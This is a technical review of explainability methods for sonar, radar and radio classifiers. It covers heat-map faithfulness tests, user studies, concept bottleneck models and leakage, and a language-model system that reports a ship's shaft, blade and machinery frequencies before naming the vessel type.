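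Researchers usually summarize the result as the area under the curve. Suppose the probability of "mine" starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 as the test removes each quarter of the pixels. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.25. A worse map might produce 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, for an area of 0.6. The insertion test starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

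Van Looy (2025) applied these tests to sonar in *Can we trust this prediction?*, a master's thesis at Ghent University. He compared LIME, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM on classifiers that separate mine-like contacts from other seabed objects in side-scan images. Score-CAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights feature maps by their measured effect on the score instead of by gradients. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM gave clearer maps than LIME and located the important regions better.

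Van Looy tested two networks, and all three methods produced more faithful and more focused maps for the more accurate one. If this holds generally, explanations would be least dependable for the classifiers that operators most need to check. The comparison used only 20 images, so the result is preliminary.

Deletion in sonar has the same problem as blacking out parts of a radar image, because the blackened pixels look like a shadow. Deleting the seabed beside an object could therefore add evidence for a mine. The blurred image at the start of an insertion test is also a problem, because it may still contain a bright patch next to a dark one. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) note in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* that most such measures come from work on ordinary photographs and may not suit remote sensing images.

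Another test changes the network instead of the image. Adebayo and colleagues introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change completely. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a method that traces positive influences back to individual pixels, stayed nearly the same even after the researchers randomized the upper layers.

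Guided backpropagation produces heat maps that look like drawings of an object's edges. In sonar images, the sharpest edges are often those of the highlight and shadow, so such a map could look convincing for almost any mine, regardless of what the network had learned.

Kares and colleagues compared guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM and LIME on seven mathematical measures. Guided backpropagation scored best on four, including deletion. They suggest it may be the better choice for audits and safety-critical uses, where faithfulness matters most, although they call the evidence inconclusive. But guided backpropagation fails the randomization test, which is a strong reason not to follow that suggestion. A method should have to pass both kinds of test, since a good deletion score evidently does not guarantee that a map depends on everything the network has learned.

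### Technology graduates, air traffic controllers and radiologists

Kares and colleagues also tested whether maps help people predict a classifier's mistakes, which is closer to calibrated trust than the mine hunters' task was. Their 166 participants, graduates in information and communication technology, each saw maps from one of the three methods. In each of 12 rounds, they studied three pictures from one category, such as ostriches, with their maps. They then estimated how often the classifier recognized that category and predicted whether it would be right about each of six more pictures.

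| Method | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Average error in estimating accuracy | Wrong predictions about pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.127 | 0.901 | 18 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.069 | 0.850 | 20 points | 39% |
| LIME | 0.128 | 0.874 | 21 points | 40% |

Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps estimated accuracy significantly better than the other two groups, but were still wrong about more than a third of the pictures. Kares and colleagues call this only slightly better than chance. Grad-CAM's small advantage may come partly from its presentation, because its colors lay over the original picture, while the guided backpropagation maps had no picture behind them.

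Satisfaction was nevertheless high, at about 4 out of 5, and neither satisfaction nor trust differed significantly between the methods. Similarly, half the mine hunters saw some use in maps that did not improve their work. Unlike the mine hunters' study, the experiment by Kares and colleagues had no group without maps, so it can rank the three methods but cannot show whether any of them is better than having no map.

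Air traffic controllers responded more favorably to a different kind of heat map. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies and selects candidate solutions, proposed new routes for aircraft on conflicting paths. One display showed only the recommended routes and instructions, while the other added a heat map of the alternatives the algorithm had tried. Green marked safe changes of course, and red marked those that brought aircraft within 7 nautical miles of each other.

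Both groups were more willing to use the tool with the heat map, and recordings of their brain activity indicated a lower mental workload. The workload difference was statistically significant but accounted for only about 1.6 percent of the variation in measured workload. Neither result shows whether the controllers resolved conflicts better or faster, and the map made no significant difference to how much they thought the tool would improve their work.

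In interviews, the experts preferred the plain display. Controllers thought it let them resolve conflicts faster, and worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and hold their attention too long. They saw more use for the map in training and planning, where time matters less, and wanted to call up the tools on demand. Their concerns are consistent with the mine hunters' slower responses.

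The lower workload is harder to compare with the mine hunters' experience, because the controllers' map contained a different kind of information. A controller could use it to see what would happen if an aircraft turned left instead of right. The equivalent for a mine hunter would be a display of how the label would change if the shadow were shorter or the object were lower, which a Grad-CAM or LIME map does not show.

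Heat maps can still help some experts. In an experiment described in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists had 35 minutes to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Researchers randomly assigned them an AI system with or without heat maps, and the heat maps improved their performance. The result may differ from mine hunting because a small lesion can be easy to overlook in a large, crowded X-ray, so pointing to it saves searching. A mine hunter classifying an object already in plain view has less to gain. This would fit Müller's finding that the effects of saliency maps depend on exactly what a task requires of people.

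### Maps for the people who build classifiers

There is a stronger case for heat maps as a tool for developers. A developer can spend an hour on one odd map, compare hundreds of others, and then change the training data to see whether the problem goes away. Müller found that heat maps helped more often when people had to judge the AI, for example by predicting its answers or detecting its biases, than when they had to judge the image.

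Natarajan and Nambiar combined four public collections of sonar images into a set of 2,989. All 167 mine images came from one collection, which contained nothing else, and all 1,334 fish images came from another. The mine images were square, while the fish images had one side twice as long as the other. A network could therefore learn to recognize the collection instead of the object, much as the radar networks learned patches of grass. A developer might look for this problem in heat maps, where heat along the borders of many mine images, or spread over empty seabed, would be a warning. Heat on the mine itself would be less informative, because the collections might also differ in brightness or sharpness there.

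In *Explainable Systematic Analysis for Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, Walker, Peeples and colleagues (2021) used LIME to study existing networks they had adapted to recognize seabed textures. They examined which changes in training improved the networks and which features mattered, and concluded that it is important to have similar numbers of examples in each class. *Interpretable AI to identify biases and build trust with end users*, a 2024 talk, proposed combining saliency maps with estimates of uncertainty to check networks that divide sonar images into types of seabed.

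Developers can pass on what they learn about a classifier's weaknesses to operators in a more usable form than a heat map. *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (2024) describes a map of the search area that shows where automatic recognition is likely to perform well or badly. A companion method groups similar stretches of seabed and lets the operator name the groups, for example as flat, sand ripples, clutter or marine growth. In tests on simulated side-scan data, the performance map agreed well with the terrain map, apart from added uncertainty directly beneath the sonar.

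An operator who sees on this display that an object lies among sand ripples, where the classifier often fails, has a specific reason to look again. The named seabed types also give a possible cause of the poor performance, which the performance map alone does not show. The display does not explain why the classifier labeled a particular object a mine.

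## Radio signals classified through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a classifier that first predicts named properties of a signal and then predicts the label from those properties alone. An operator can read the properties and correct any that are wrong to get a new label. In 2021, two researchers built concept bottlenecks that recognized types of radio signal with no loss of accuracy compared with an ordinary network. Later research, mostly on photographs and X-rays, has found that the values in a bottleneck do not always mean what their names suggest.

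### Modulation, and why a listener has to identify it

A radio transmitter sends data by modulating a steady wave, which means varying its amplitude (strength), frequency or phase (position in its cycle). Analog modulation, used in AM and FM broadcasts, varies the wave continuously, while digital modulation switches it between a fixed set of states called symbols. The number of symbols is called the order, and each symbol carries log₂(order) bits.

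Phase-shift keying (PSK) changes only the phase. BPSK has two phases and carries one bit per symbol, QPSK has four phases, and 8PSK has eight. Quadrature amplitude modulation (QAM) changes both amplitude and phase. 16QAM uses 16 combinations of the two and carries four bits per symbol. Frequency-shift keying (FSK) switches between frequencies.

A receiver that treats 16QAM as 8PSK will recover the wrong bits. Someone monitoring an unknown transmitter doesn't know its settings, so identifying the modulation is a critical step before decoding, as *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning* (2026) explains. According to *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025), the military was the first to develop automatic recognition, and civilian uses now include surveillance of illegal signals.

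### Two networks joined by a list of concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea by splitting a classifier into two networks. The first, g, predicts the concepts from the input x, c = g(x). The second, f, predicts the class from the concepts alone, y = f(c), so any information about the input has to pass through c. In one of their two applications, x was a knee X-ray, the concepts included bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and y was the severity of arthritis.

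There are three ways to train the pair. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts, while f learns to predict the class from the true concept values. Only in use does f receive g's predictions, including the wrong ones. Sequential training prepares g in the same way but then trains f on g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's usual mistakes. Joint training adjusts both networks at once to minimize

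L = L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λ × L_c(g(x), c)

L_y is the error in the predicted class, L_c is the error in the predicted concepts, and λ sets the weight of L_c. If λ is zero, training does not make the intermediate values match their named concepts, and the result is an ordinary network.

### The 2021 modulation classifier

*Explainable Neural Network-based Modulation Classification via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Wong and McPherson, 2021) applies all three methods to radio. The input is 128 successive samples of a signal, each a pair of numbers that together give its amplitude and phase. Four of the five chosen concepts are yes-or-no properties, and the fifth is 1/log₂(order), or zero if the signal has no order. The table gives the correct concept values for eight of the nine classes, leaving out the class for noise with no signal.

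| Type | Analog | Amplitude varies | Phase varies | Frequency varies | Order value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| QPSK | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 8PSK | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 16QAM | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 64QAM | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| FSK | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AM | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrowband FM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Wong and McPherson generated all the signals in software, with 10,000 training examples per class. The signals ranged from as strong as the noise (0 decibels) to 100 times as strong (20 decibels). They also tested the networks on signals noisier (−5 to −1 decibels) and cleaner (21 to 25 decibels) than any in training.

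| Network | Accuracy at familiar noise levels | Accuracy at unfamiliar noise levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.2% | 68.4% |
| Independent bottleneck | 86.7% | 71.5% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 86.9% | 70.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 87.2% | 68.8% |

Passing everything through five numbers did not reduce accuracy here at familiar noise levels, but the differences are too small to show that bottlenecks are better. The simulation also left out fading and echoes off buildings, which affect real signals.

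The joint bottleneck was the most accurate at familiar noise levels but predicted the concepts less well. Its predicted order values for 16QAM and 64QAM merged into a single range, while the independent bottleneck kept them apart. The coding may have made merging easier, because the correct values for 16QAM and 64QAM are only 0.08 apart. Giving BPSK and QPSK the same halfway value would produce 36 times as much squared error as doing so for 16QAM and 64QAM.

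Wong and McPherson then tested six modulation types absent from training. The first network still predicted well whether these signals were analog and whether their phase or amplitude varied. It did worse on frequency and order, especially for wideband FM and for MSK and GFSK, two relatives of FSK.

They did not test whether the classifier could name the new types. To make that possible, an engineer would have to retrain the second network with the new types' concept values and labels. Even then, the five concepts could not separate all of them. MSK and GFSK are digital, vary the frequency and have an order of two, so they have the same correct values as FSK. Wideband FM likewise matches narrowband FM, and the new AM variant matches the old one. Only 16PSK and 32QAM have unique combinations of concept values.

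### Correcting a concept

Suppose a monitoring operator receives a 16QAM signal, and the first network outputs 0 for analog, 0.3 for amplitude, 1 for phase, 0 for frequency and 0.26 for order. To simplify, assume the second network picks the type whose row in the concept table has the smallest sum of squared differences from these values.

| | Amplitude value | Distance from 8PSK | Distance from 16QAM | Label |
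|---|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 8PSK |
| After correction | 1 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 16QAM |

The operator looks at a plot of the received symbols, where a point's distance from the center is its amplitude. In 8PSK, all the points would lie on one ring. This plot is too noisy to count the points, but they clearly lie at several distances from the center. The operator changes the amplitude value to 1, and the label becomes 16QAM.

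This kind of correction is most useful when a concept is easier to judge than the class. An operator who could count 16 points would not need the classifier. The operator may also need a longer recording than the network's 128 samples, which contain only 16 to 32 symbols.

Wong and McPherson did not test corrections by operators. Their real second network has 5,129 adjustable parameters, which makes it harder to follow than the stand-in. An operator could therefore read the five values but not the calculation that turns them into a label.

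Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in predicted severity from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The independent bottleneck did best when all ten were corrected. These figures are optimistic, since a real expert would sometimes make a wrong correction.

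A heat map doesn't allow this, because software computes it after the prediction and changing its colors would not change the label. An operator could hide part of the input and run the classifier again, but that removes evidence instead of correcting how the network interpreted it. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, also argue that heat maps of radio signals are insufficient unless someone translates them into radio terms, such as modulation patterns.

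### Choosing and labeling the concepts in advance

Someone has to choose the concepts and label every training example with their correct values. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that these labels are harder to obtain than class labels. Modulation is an unusually easy case, because the modulation type determines all five values. In sonar, "cargo ship" does not determine the number of propeller blades, so someone would have to find that number for each recording.

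The extra labeling can reduce the number of training examples needed. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that a sequential bottleneck trained on a quarter of the examples did about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them. On bird photographs, however, bottlenecks using 112 concepts, such as wing color and beak shape, misidentified 20 to 24 percent of the birds, compared with 17.5 percent for an ordinary network.

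*AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method that extracts concepts from an existing "teacher" network and names them automatically, without human labels. The method chooses concepts that reproduce the teacher's answers, whether or not those answers have a sound basis. If the teacher were a radar network that recognized vehicles by the grass around them, the bottleneck would probably rely on grass too. But if the automatic name were accurate, an operator could see "grass" in the list of concepts.

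A missing concept limits accuracy however well the networks learn the others. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes designs that avoid this limit by giving the second network additional information about the input. But as Koh and colleagues had noted, an operator can then no longer cleanly correct one concept, because the additional information may also reflect it.

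### Leakage

Extra information can reach the second network even without a separate channel. Suppose a jointly trained modulation classifier gives an amplitude value of 0.95 for every 16QAM signal and 1.05 for every 64QAM signal. Both round to 1, the correct value. But the second network could learn to output "64QAM" whenever the value is above 1, using a difference that has nothing to do with whether the amplitude varies.

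This is leakage, and it can make a correction harmful. If an operator changes the value for a 64QAM signal from 1.05 to the true value of 1, the label changes from right to wrong.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage using mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A predicted concept ĉ leaks information about the class y if

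I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

where c is the concept's true value. If 16QAM and 64QAM are equally common, the true amplitude value reveals nothing about which of the two a signal is, because it is 1 for both. The leaky value reveals one full bit, enough to tell them apart every time. A concept can also leak information about other concepts.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained bottlenecks on one knee concept at a time and found early evidence that a joint bottleneck's concept values can contain extra information. For one of the ten concepts, predicting severity from the true value gave a typical error of 0.80. The error was nearly the same with an independent bottleneck (0.79), but only 0.44 with a joint one. The joint bottleneck did almost as well with this one concept as with all ten (0.42), so its single value must have contained much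 more than the concept.

Wong and McPherson did not test for leakage. Their joint bottleneck was the most accurate even though its order values no longer separated 16QAM from 64QAM, so some of the missing information might have passed through the other values. But all their networks confused these two types more than any others, and the accuracy differences are too small to show whether leakage occurred.

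Parisini and colleagues identify four main causes of leakage: too little weight on the concepts in training, concept values that can hold more detail than the concepts, an incomplete set of concepts, and a second network too simple to learn how the concepts determine the class. In their experiments on eight datasets, bottlenecks with more leakage tended to respond worse to corrections, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. Bottlenecks trained independently and restricted to yes-or-no values did not leak.

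For modulation, independent training therefore looks like the better choice. The second network learns from the true values, so it cannot learn a hidden code. Accuracy was 0.6 percentage points lower than with joint training, but independent training gave the best results at unfamiliar noise levels.

### Detecting and reducing leakage

An operator could not spot leakage from the network's accuracy or by checking the concepts, since every concept might be correct. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps it predict "male". *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) adds that a leaky value can't be read as the probability that the concept is present. A value of 0.8 for "diesel engine" might partly reflect the type of ship.

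Developers can test for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training examples and retraining. Shuffled labels carry no information about their examples, so a classifier that relies on the concepts' meanings should do no better than guessing. If it does better, it must be getting class information some other way. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a new design showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one, while an older design leaked strongly.

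Other remedies change how the model is trained. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes limiting each value to information about its own concept. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a penalty that lowered a measure of leakage about the class by 30 percent, from 0.208 to 0.145. The concepts also became more accurate, with their error falling by about half.

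However, a low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, one of which scored almost zero because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts contained no hidden information about the class, but they also did not explain the label.

### An argument for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when the concepts are incomplete, as they usually are in practice. Among the paper's bird classifiers, which were trained with only 22 concepts, a strict bottleneck identified 47.6 percent of the birds correctly, while one with 500 extra unnamed values identified 73.3 percent and predicted the concepts about equally well.

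The extra values could have made corrections useless, so Espinosa Zarlenga also trained the classifier to predict the right class when all its concepts were set to their true values. Corrections then improved its accuracy. He concludes that a partial explanation from an accurate classifier is better than one from a much less accurate classifier, which also can't fully explain the birds.

But an operator rarely has time to correct every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tested partial corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They trained bird classifiers with 50 concepts and unnamed extra values, then corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, correcting every concept improved predictions slightly on average. Yet in 91.2 percent of the orders, predictions were worse at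 some point than before any correction.

Correcting a concept can make the prediction worse, probably because a partly corrected list can be a combination that was not in the second network's training data. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for every correction that did this, which cut the share of correction sequences with a harmful stage to 51.4 percent. The remaining harm was very small, and the average worst increase in error fell by 93 percent. Accuracy stayed at about 78 percent.

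Espinosa Zarlenga's argument is convincing for tasks where nobody can list all the useful concepts, which may include identifying ships by sound. It is weaker for the nine modulation classes, where five concepts were enough to match an ordinary network. If a classifier uses unnamed values, the operator should know that the label depends only partly on the concepts, and that correcting one may not help.

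### What a named value responds to

A concept value can be correct and free of leakage but still depend on the wrong part of the input. Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to see which parts of bird photographs influenced each concept. The value for leg color did not depend on the leg, and the value for wing pattern depended on the whole bird. This was true of independent bottlenecks as well as joint ones, so preventing leakage does not solve the problem. The evidence is only suggestive, because Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that heat maps may be poorly suited to studying bottlenecks.

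The labels make this behavior likely because, in the bird training data, every bird of a species has the same concept values, whatever its photograph shows. A network could learn to recognize a crow and then output "black wings" without detecting them in the image. An operator who saw "black wings" and "crow" might assume the network had used the wings to identify the bird, when it had inferred the wings from the species.

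The modulation classifier has the same weakness, because each modulation type always has the same five concept values. The first network could recognize 16QAM as a whole and output the matching row of the table. The six unseen types help check for this, since the network could not have memorized their values. It did well on analog, amplitude and phase for these types, which suggests that it learned something general about those properties. It did worse on frequency and order, where it seems to have relied partly on features of the familiar types.

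Named concepts can still make a classifier less dependent on misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then switched the backgrounds for testing. An ordinary network misidentified 63 percent of the birds, while the bottleneck networks misidentified 48 to 50 percent. A concept like "black wings" applies to many species, so it appears against many backgrounds and is hard to predict from the background alone. The same approach might make radar networks rely less on grass, if the concepts describe the vehicles and each applies to several types.

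### Naming the units of a finished network

Researchers can also train an ordinary network and then look for units inside it that seem to match concepts, instead of building the concepts in. Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, did this with two music classifiers, one for five genres (94 percent accurate) and one for five instruments (81 percent accurate).

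The researchers described each three-second clip with 57 acoustic measurements, which the classifiers also took as input. They turned some of these measurements into tags. Clips in the loudest quarter were tagged "Loud", clips in the quietest quarter were tagged "Soft", and clips in between got neither tag. Other tags included "Bright", "Rich" and "Noisy".

They then studied the 32 units in each classifier's last hidden layer. For each unit, they collected the clips that produced at least 60 percent of its maximum output and those that produced no more than 20 percent. A program searched for a combination of tags that fitted the first group but not the second, such as "Bright and not Rich".

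Das and Hitzler checked each description by taking new clips that fitted it and counting how many strongly activated the unit. If at least half did, they used a statistical test on further clips to see whether the unit responded more strongly to clips that fitted the description than to those that did not. Seven of the 32 units in the genre classifier passed both checks, as did nine of the 32 in the instrument classifier.

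This is reasonable evidence that some units respond to describable kinds of sound. The genre result is more convincing because the new clips came from a different music collection. But the first check used only ten clips per unit, and five successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate from about 19 to 81 percent.

The method's task was also easier than it would be with a sonar or radio network that works from raw signals. The tags are simplified versions of numbers that the classifiers had already received as input, so a match does not show that a network learned to detect loudness or brightness from raw signals. The descriptions also do not fully identify the units. Two of the genre classifier's units that passed both steps share the description "Pure and Soft", which does not show how they differ. Most of the other units have no reliable description.

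Das and Hitzler did not test whether changing a unit's output changes the label, so a named unit might have little influence on the prediction. They also did not test whether the descriptions help people. Koh and colleagues point out more generally that when names are added after training, researchers may be able to read a concept from a network's units but not know how to change that concept alone. An operator who disagreed with "Noisy and Soft" would have no value to correct.

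## Ship sounds classified through stated physical evidence

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues described a sonar system that writes down a vessel's shaft rate, blade rate and machinery frequencies before it names the type of vessel. Operators already read these quantities from LOFAR and DEMON displays, so they can check each figure against the screen. Xu and colleagues had listed using physical knowledge in this way as a future direction for explainable underwater recognition. In simulated recordings with moderate noise, Zhang's system classified 97.4 percent of vessels correctly. But tests in which the researchers changed the written evidence showed that the system's classification depends only partly on it.

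### From sound to evidence to label

Zhang and colleagues describe the system as a chain with three steps:

F = Φ(X)
E = g(F, P)
D = h(E)

X is the recording and any other input, such as a chart of the seabed. Φ converts X into features, F. P is background knowledge written as text. The function g turns the features and background knowledge into written evidence, E, and h turns the evidence into a decision, D. One language model performs both g and h. The last formula includes the evidence but not the sound, so the system is formally a strict concept bottleneck.

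An encoder network computes the features from three spectrograms of the same eight seconds of sound. A log-Mel spectrogram shows how energy is spread from 10 to 12,000 Hz. A line spectrogram, similar to a LOFAR display, covers only 0.5 to 300 Hz but in steps of 0.25 Hz, which separates closely spaced tones. The third is a DEMON spectrogram of the noise between 100 and 6,000 Hz.

The researchers first trained the encoder on four physical tasks, without using vessel types. It had to estimate the shaft rate, decide whether the shaft was speeding up, slowing down or steady, estimate the blade rate, and find the basic frequencies of two machines on board. For each task, it learned how much weight to give each picture. The table shows its accuracy in moderate noise. A machinery estimate counts as correct if it is within 1 Hz.

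| Input | Shaft rate | Shaft trend | Blade rate | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-Mel only | 52% | 53% | 22% | 66% |
| Line spectrogram only | 99% | 91% | 92% | 28% |
| DEMON only | 60% | 53% | 75% | 22% |
| All three | 99% | 92% | 93% | 70% |
| All three, weighted by task | 99% | 99% | 98% | 81% |

The log-Mel spectrogram was the best single input for identifying machinery, although it is much coarser than the line spectrogram. This is possibly because each simulated machine also produces tones at up to eight times its basic frequency, many of them above 300 Hz. The encoder may therefore infer a machine at 165 Hz partly from much higher tones. An operator who looked for a line at 165 Hz could confirm the machine's frequency but might not be looking at the evidence the encoder used.

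Zhang and colleagues then connected the encoder to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model with about four billion parameters. They left the language model's weights unchanged and trained small added modules on recordings paired with example reports. The figures in those reports came from the simulation's settings, and another language model had used the same figures to write each report's closing explanation.

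### A cargo ship turning at 100 revolutions a minute

One of the system's sample reports lists a steady shaft rate of 1.67 Hz, a blade rate of 6.69 Hz, machinery at 74.76 and 165.0 Hz, and then the vessel type, "Cargo". The shaft rate equals about 100 revolutions a minute. The blade rate is the shaft rate multiplied by the number of blades, so an operator can divide 6.69 by 1.67 to find that the propeller has four blades, which the report doesn't state.

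The division is also a quick check, because the number of blades must be a whole number. It won't catch every mistake, though. If the system had wrongly reported 8.35 Hz, the division would still give a whole number, five, and the operator would have to look at the DEMON display to see whether the peak was at 6.69 or 8.35 Hz.

The next table compares the report with the ranges from which the simulation drew each type of vessel.

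| Vessel | Blades | Shaft rate (Hz) | Lower machinery frequency (Hz) | Higher machinery frequency (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo ship | 3–5 | 1.3–2.5 | 60–80 | 145–175 |
| Passenger ship | 3–5 | 1.6–2.75 | 90–110 | 175–205 |
| Fishing vessel | 3–5 | 2–3.2 | 55–75 | 115–145 |
| Motorboat | 5–6 | 1.4–2.4 | 105–125 | 220–250 |
| Sample report | 4 | 1.67 | 74.76 | 165.0 |

The shaft turns too slowly for a fishing vessel, and a motorboat's propeller would have more blades. That leaves a cargo ship or a passenger ship, and the machinery frequencies rule out the passenger ship. The higher machinery frequency alone is enough to tell the four types apart, because its ranges for the four types don't overlap.

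The report ends with a prose explanation that repeats the figures and classifies the vessel as cargo "based on the combined acoustic characteristics", without mentioning that 165 Hz rules out a passenger ship. An operator who didn't know the ranges couldn't tell from it why the label was "cargo". The explanation also can't have influenced the label, because a language model writes in order and the vessel type comes first. Only the figures above the label could have influenced it.

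The figures are useful even when the system can't identify the vessel type. In another sample, the shaft slows from 2.07 to 1.96 Hz, the machinery frequencies are 136.46 and 185.30 Hz, and the system labels the vessel type "unknown". The higher machinery frequency would suit a passenger ship, but the lower one is outside the range for all four types. The operator still learns that the contact has a four-bladed propeller and is slowing down.

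### Accuracy on simulated ships

Zhang and colleagues simulated 400 ships of each type and 400 "unknown" ships whose combinations of settings matched none of the four types. They simulated each ship in four operating states (slow, fast, accelerating and decelerating), which gave 8,000 sounds. They then passed each sound through three combinations of sea conditions and background noise at each of two noise levels, which made 48,000 recordings. The ship sounds were synthetic, but the background noise came from real ocean recordings. A standard ray-tracing program calculated how the sound would travel and echo in three areas off Korea.

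Each simulated ship appeared in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so the system couldn't score well by memorizing ships. The ship's signal was between about a third and three times as powerful as the background in moderate noise, and between a hundredth and a third as powerful in heavy noise.

| Measure | Moderate noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|
| Correct vessel type | 97.4% | 86.1% |
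| Correct operating state | 87.7% | 74.1% |
| Correct shaft trend | 97.6% | 89.1% |
| Average error in starting shaft rate | 0.014 Hz | 0.017 Hz |
| Average error in starting blade rate | 0.15 Hz | 0.73 Hz |
| Average error in machinery frequencies | 1.5 Hz | 11.3 Hz |

The shaft rate was accurate to about one revolution a minute even in heavy noise. The machinery frequencies, which best separate the vessel types, were much less reliable and deteriorated most as noise increased. When Zhang and colleagues tested the encoder separately, it placed 81 percent of these frequencies within 1 Hz in moderate noise but only 34 percent in heavy noise.

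The report includes no warning about this. It estimates the noise level but gives machinery frequencies to the same precision however uncertain they are. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a calibrated confidence level to each figure. Operators could then rely on the shaft rate while treating the machinery frequencies with caution.

The simulation defines the vessel classes by the same quantities that the system reports. It gives every cargo ship a machine frequency between 145 and 175 Hz and every passenger ship one between 175 and 205 Hz. Real ships may not fit these ranges, and a ferry could easily have the same generator as a freighter. The 97.4 percent vessel accuracy therefore measures how well the system can recover the simulation's settings from noisy sound, not how well those settings would separate real ships.

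Zhang and colleagues also don't compare their system with an ordinary deep classifier trained on the same recordings to give only a label, so readers can't tell whether writing down the evidence lowers accuracy, improves it or makes no difference.

### General audio-language models

The researchers did compare it with two audio-language models, which can answer written questions about a recording. Audio-Flamingo-Next and Qwen2.5-Omni correctly identified the type of about 25 percent of the vessels, the same as guessing among four types. They also always described the shaft as stable, which was right half the time. After further training on the same simulated reports, Qwen2.5-Omni reached only 28.2 percent in moderate noise, and Audio-Flamingo-Next did not improve.

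Zhang and colleagues trained their own encoder on shaft, blade and machinery frequencies but left these models' audio encoders unchanged, which put the models at a disadvantage. The comparison is good evidence that an encoder designed for speech and music isn't enough for this task, but it doesn't show that stating the physical evidence first improves recognition, because these models produced the same kind of report after their extra training.

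*UA-Bench* (Sun, An and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open audio-language models on a wider range of simulated underwater sounds, without training them for the task. Each model had to decide whether a sound was a deliberate transmission, such as a sonar pulse, or vessel noise. If it was right, it then had to choose the exact class and explain its choice. With 13 classes, guessing would score 7.7 percent. The models scored between 2.0 and 13.1 percent.

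Sun and colleagues also replaced every recording with silence of the same length and asked the same questions. A model that scores equally well on silence isn't using the sound to choose the exact class. The table shows five of the models. An explanation "fits the label" if it uses terms appropriate to the class the model chose and none that belong only to other classes.

| Model | Exact class correct, with sound | Exact class correct, with silence | Explanations that fit the label |
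|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 13.1% | 8.4% | 58% |
| MiDashengLM | 10.3% | 10.3% | 30% |
| Audio-Flamingo-Next | 8.1% | 5.7% | 20% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 6.1% | 7.5% | 63% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2.0% | 1.7% | 88% |

Gemma-4-12B had the lowest accuracy of the nine models, but its explanations matched its labels better than any other model's did. This is partly because it often output a message that it had received no audio, so only 717 of its answers included an explanation. Even so, an operator who chose a model by how well its explanations matched its answers would have chosen the least accurate one.

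Even the best result, in which Qwen2.5-Omni correctly identified 91.5 percent of naval vessels, gives little reason for trust. The model correctly identified only 19.8 percent of vessels across the five types, so it probably answered "naval vessel" for most ships. The sound did help some models with the easier decision of separating transmissions from vessel noise. It raised Audio-Flamingo-Next's accuracy on that decision by 29.5 percentage points, but its accuracy on the exact class by only 2.3 points. UA-Bench did not include closed commercial models, which might do better.

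### Changing the evidence

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their system's written evidence affects its label. They kept the recording the same but replaced figures in the report before the language model reached the vessel type. One version of the test used the true figures from the simulation. Others used false figures for the machinery, the shaft rate, the blade rate, or all three.

False evidence lowered accuracy sharply. False machinery frequencies lowered it more than any other single change, which makes sense because they separate the types well. Replacing all the evidence lowered it further. The figures in the report therefore influence the label.

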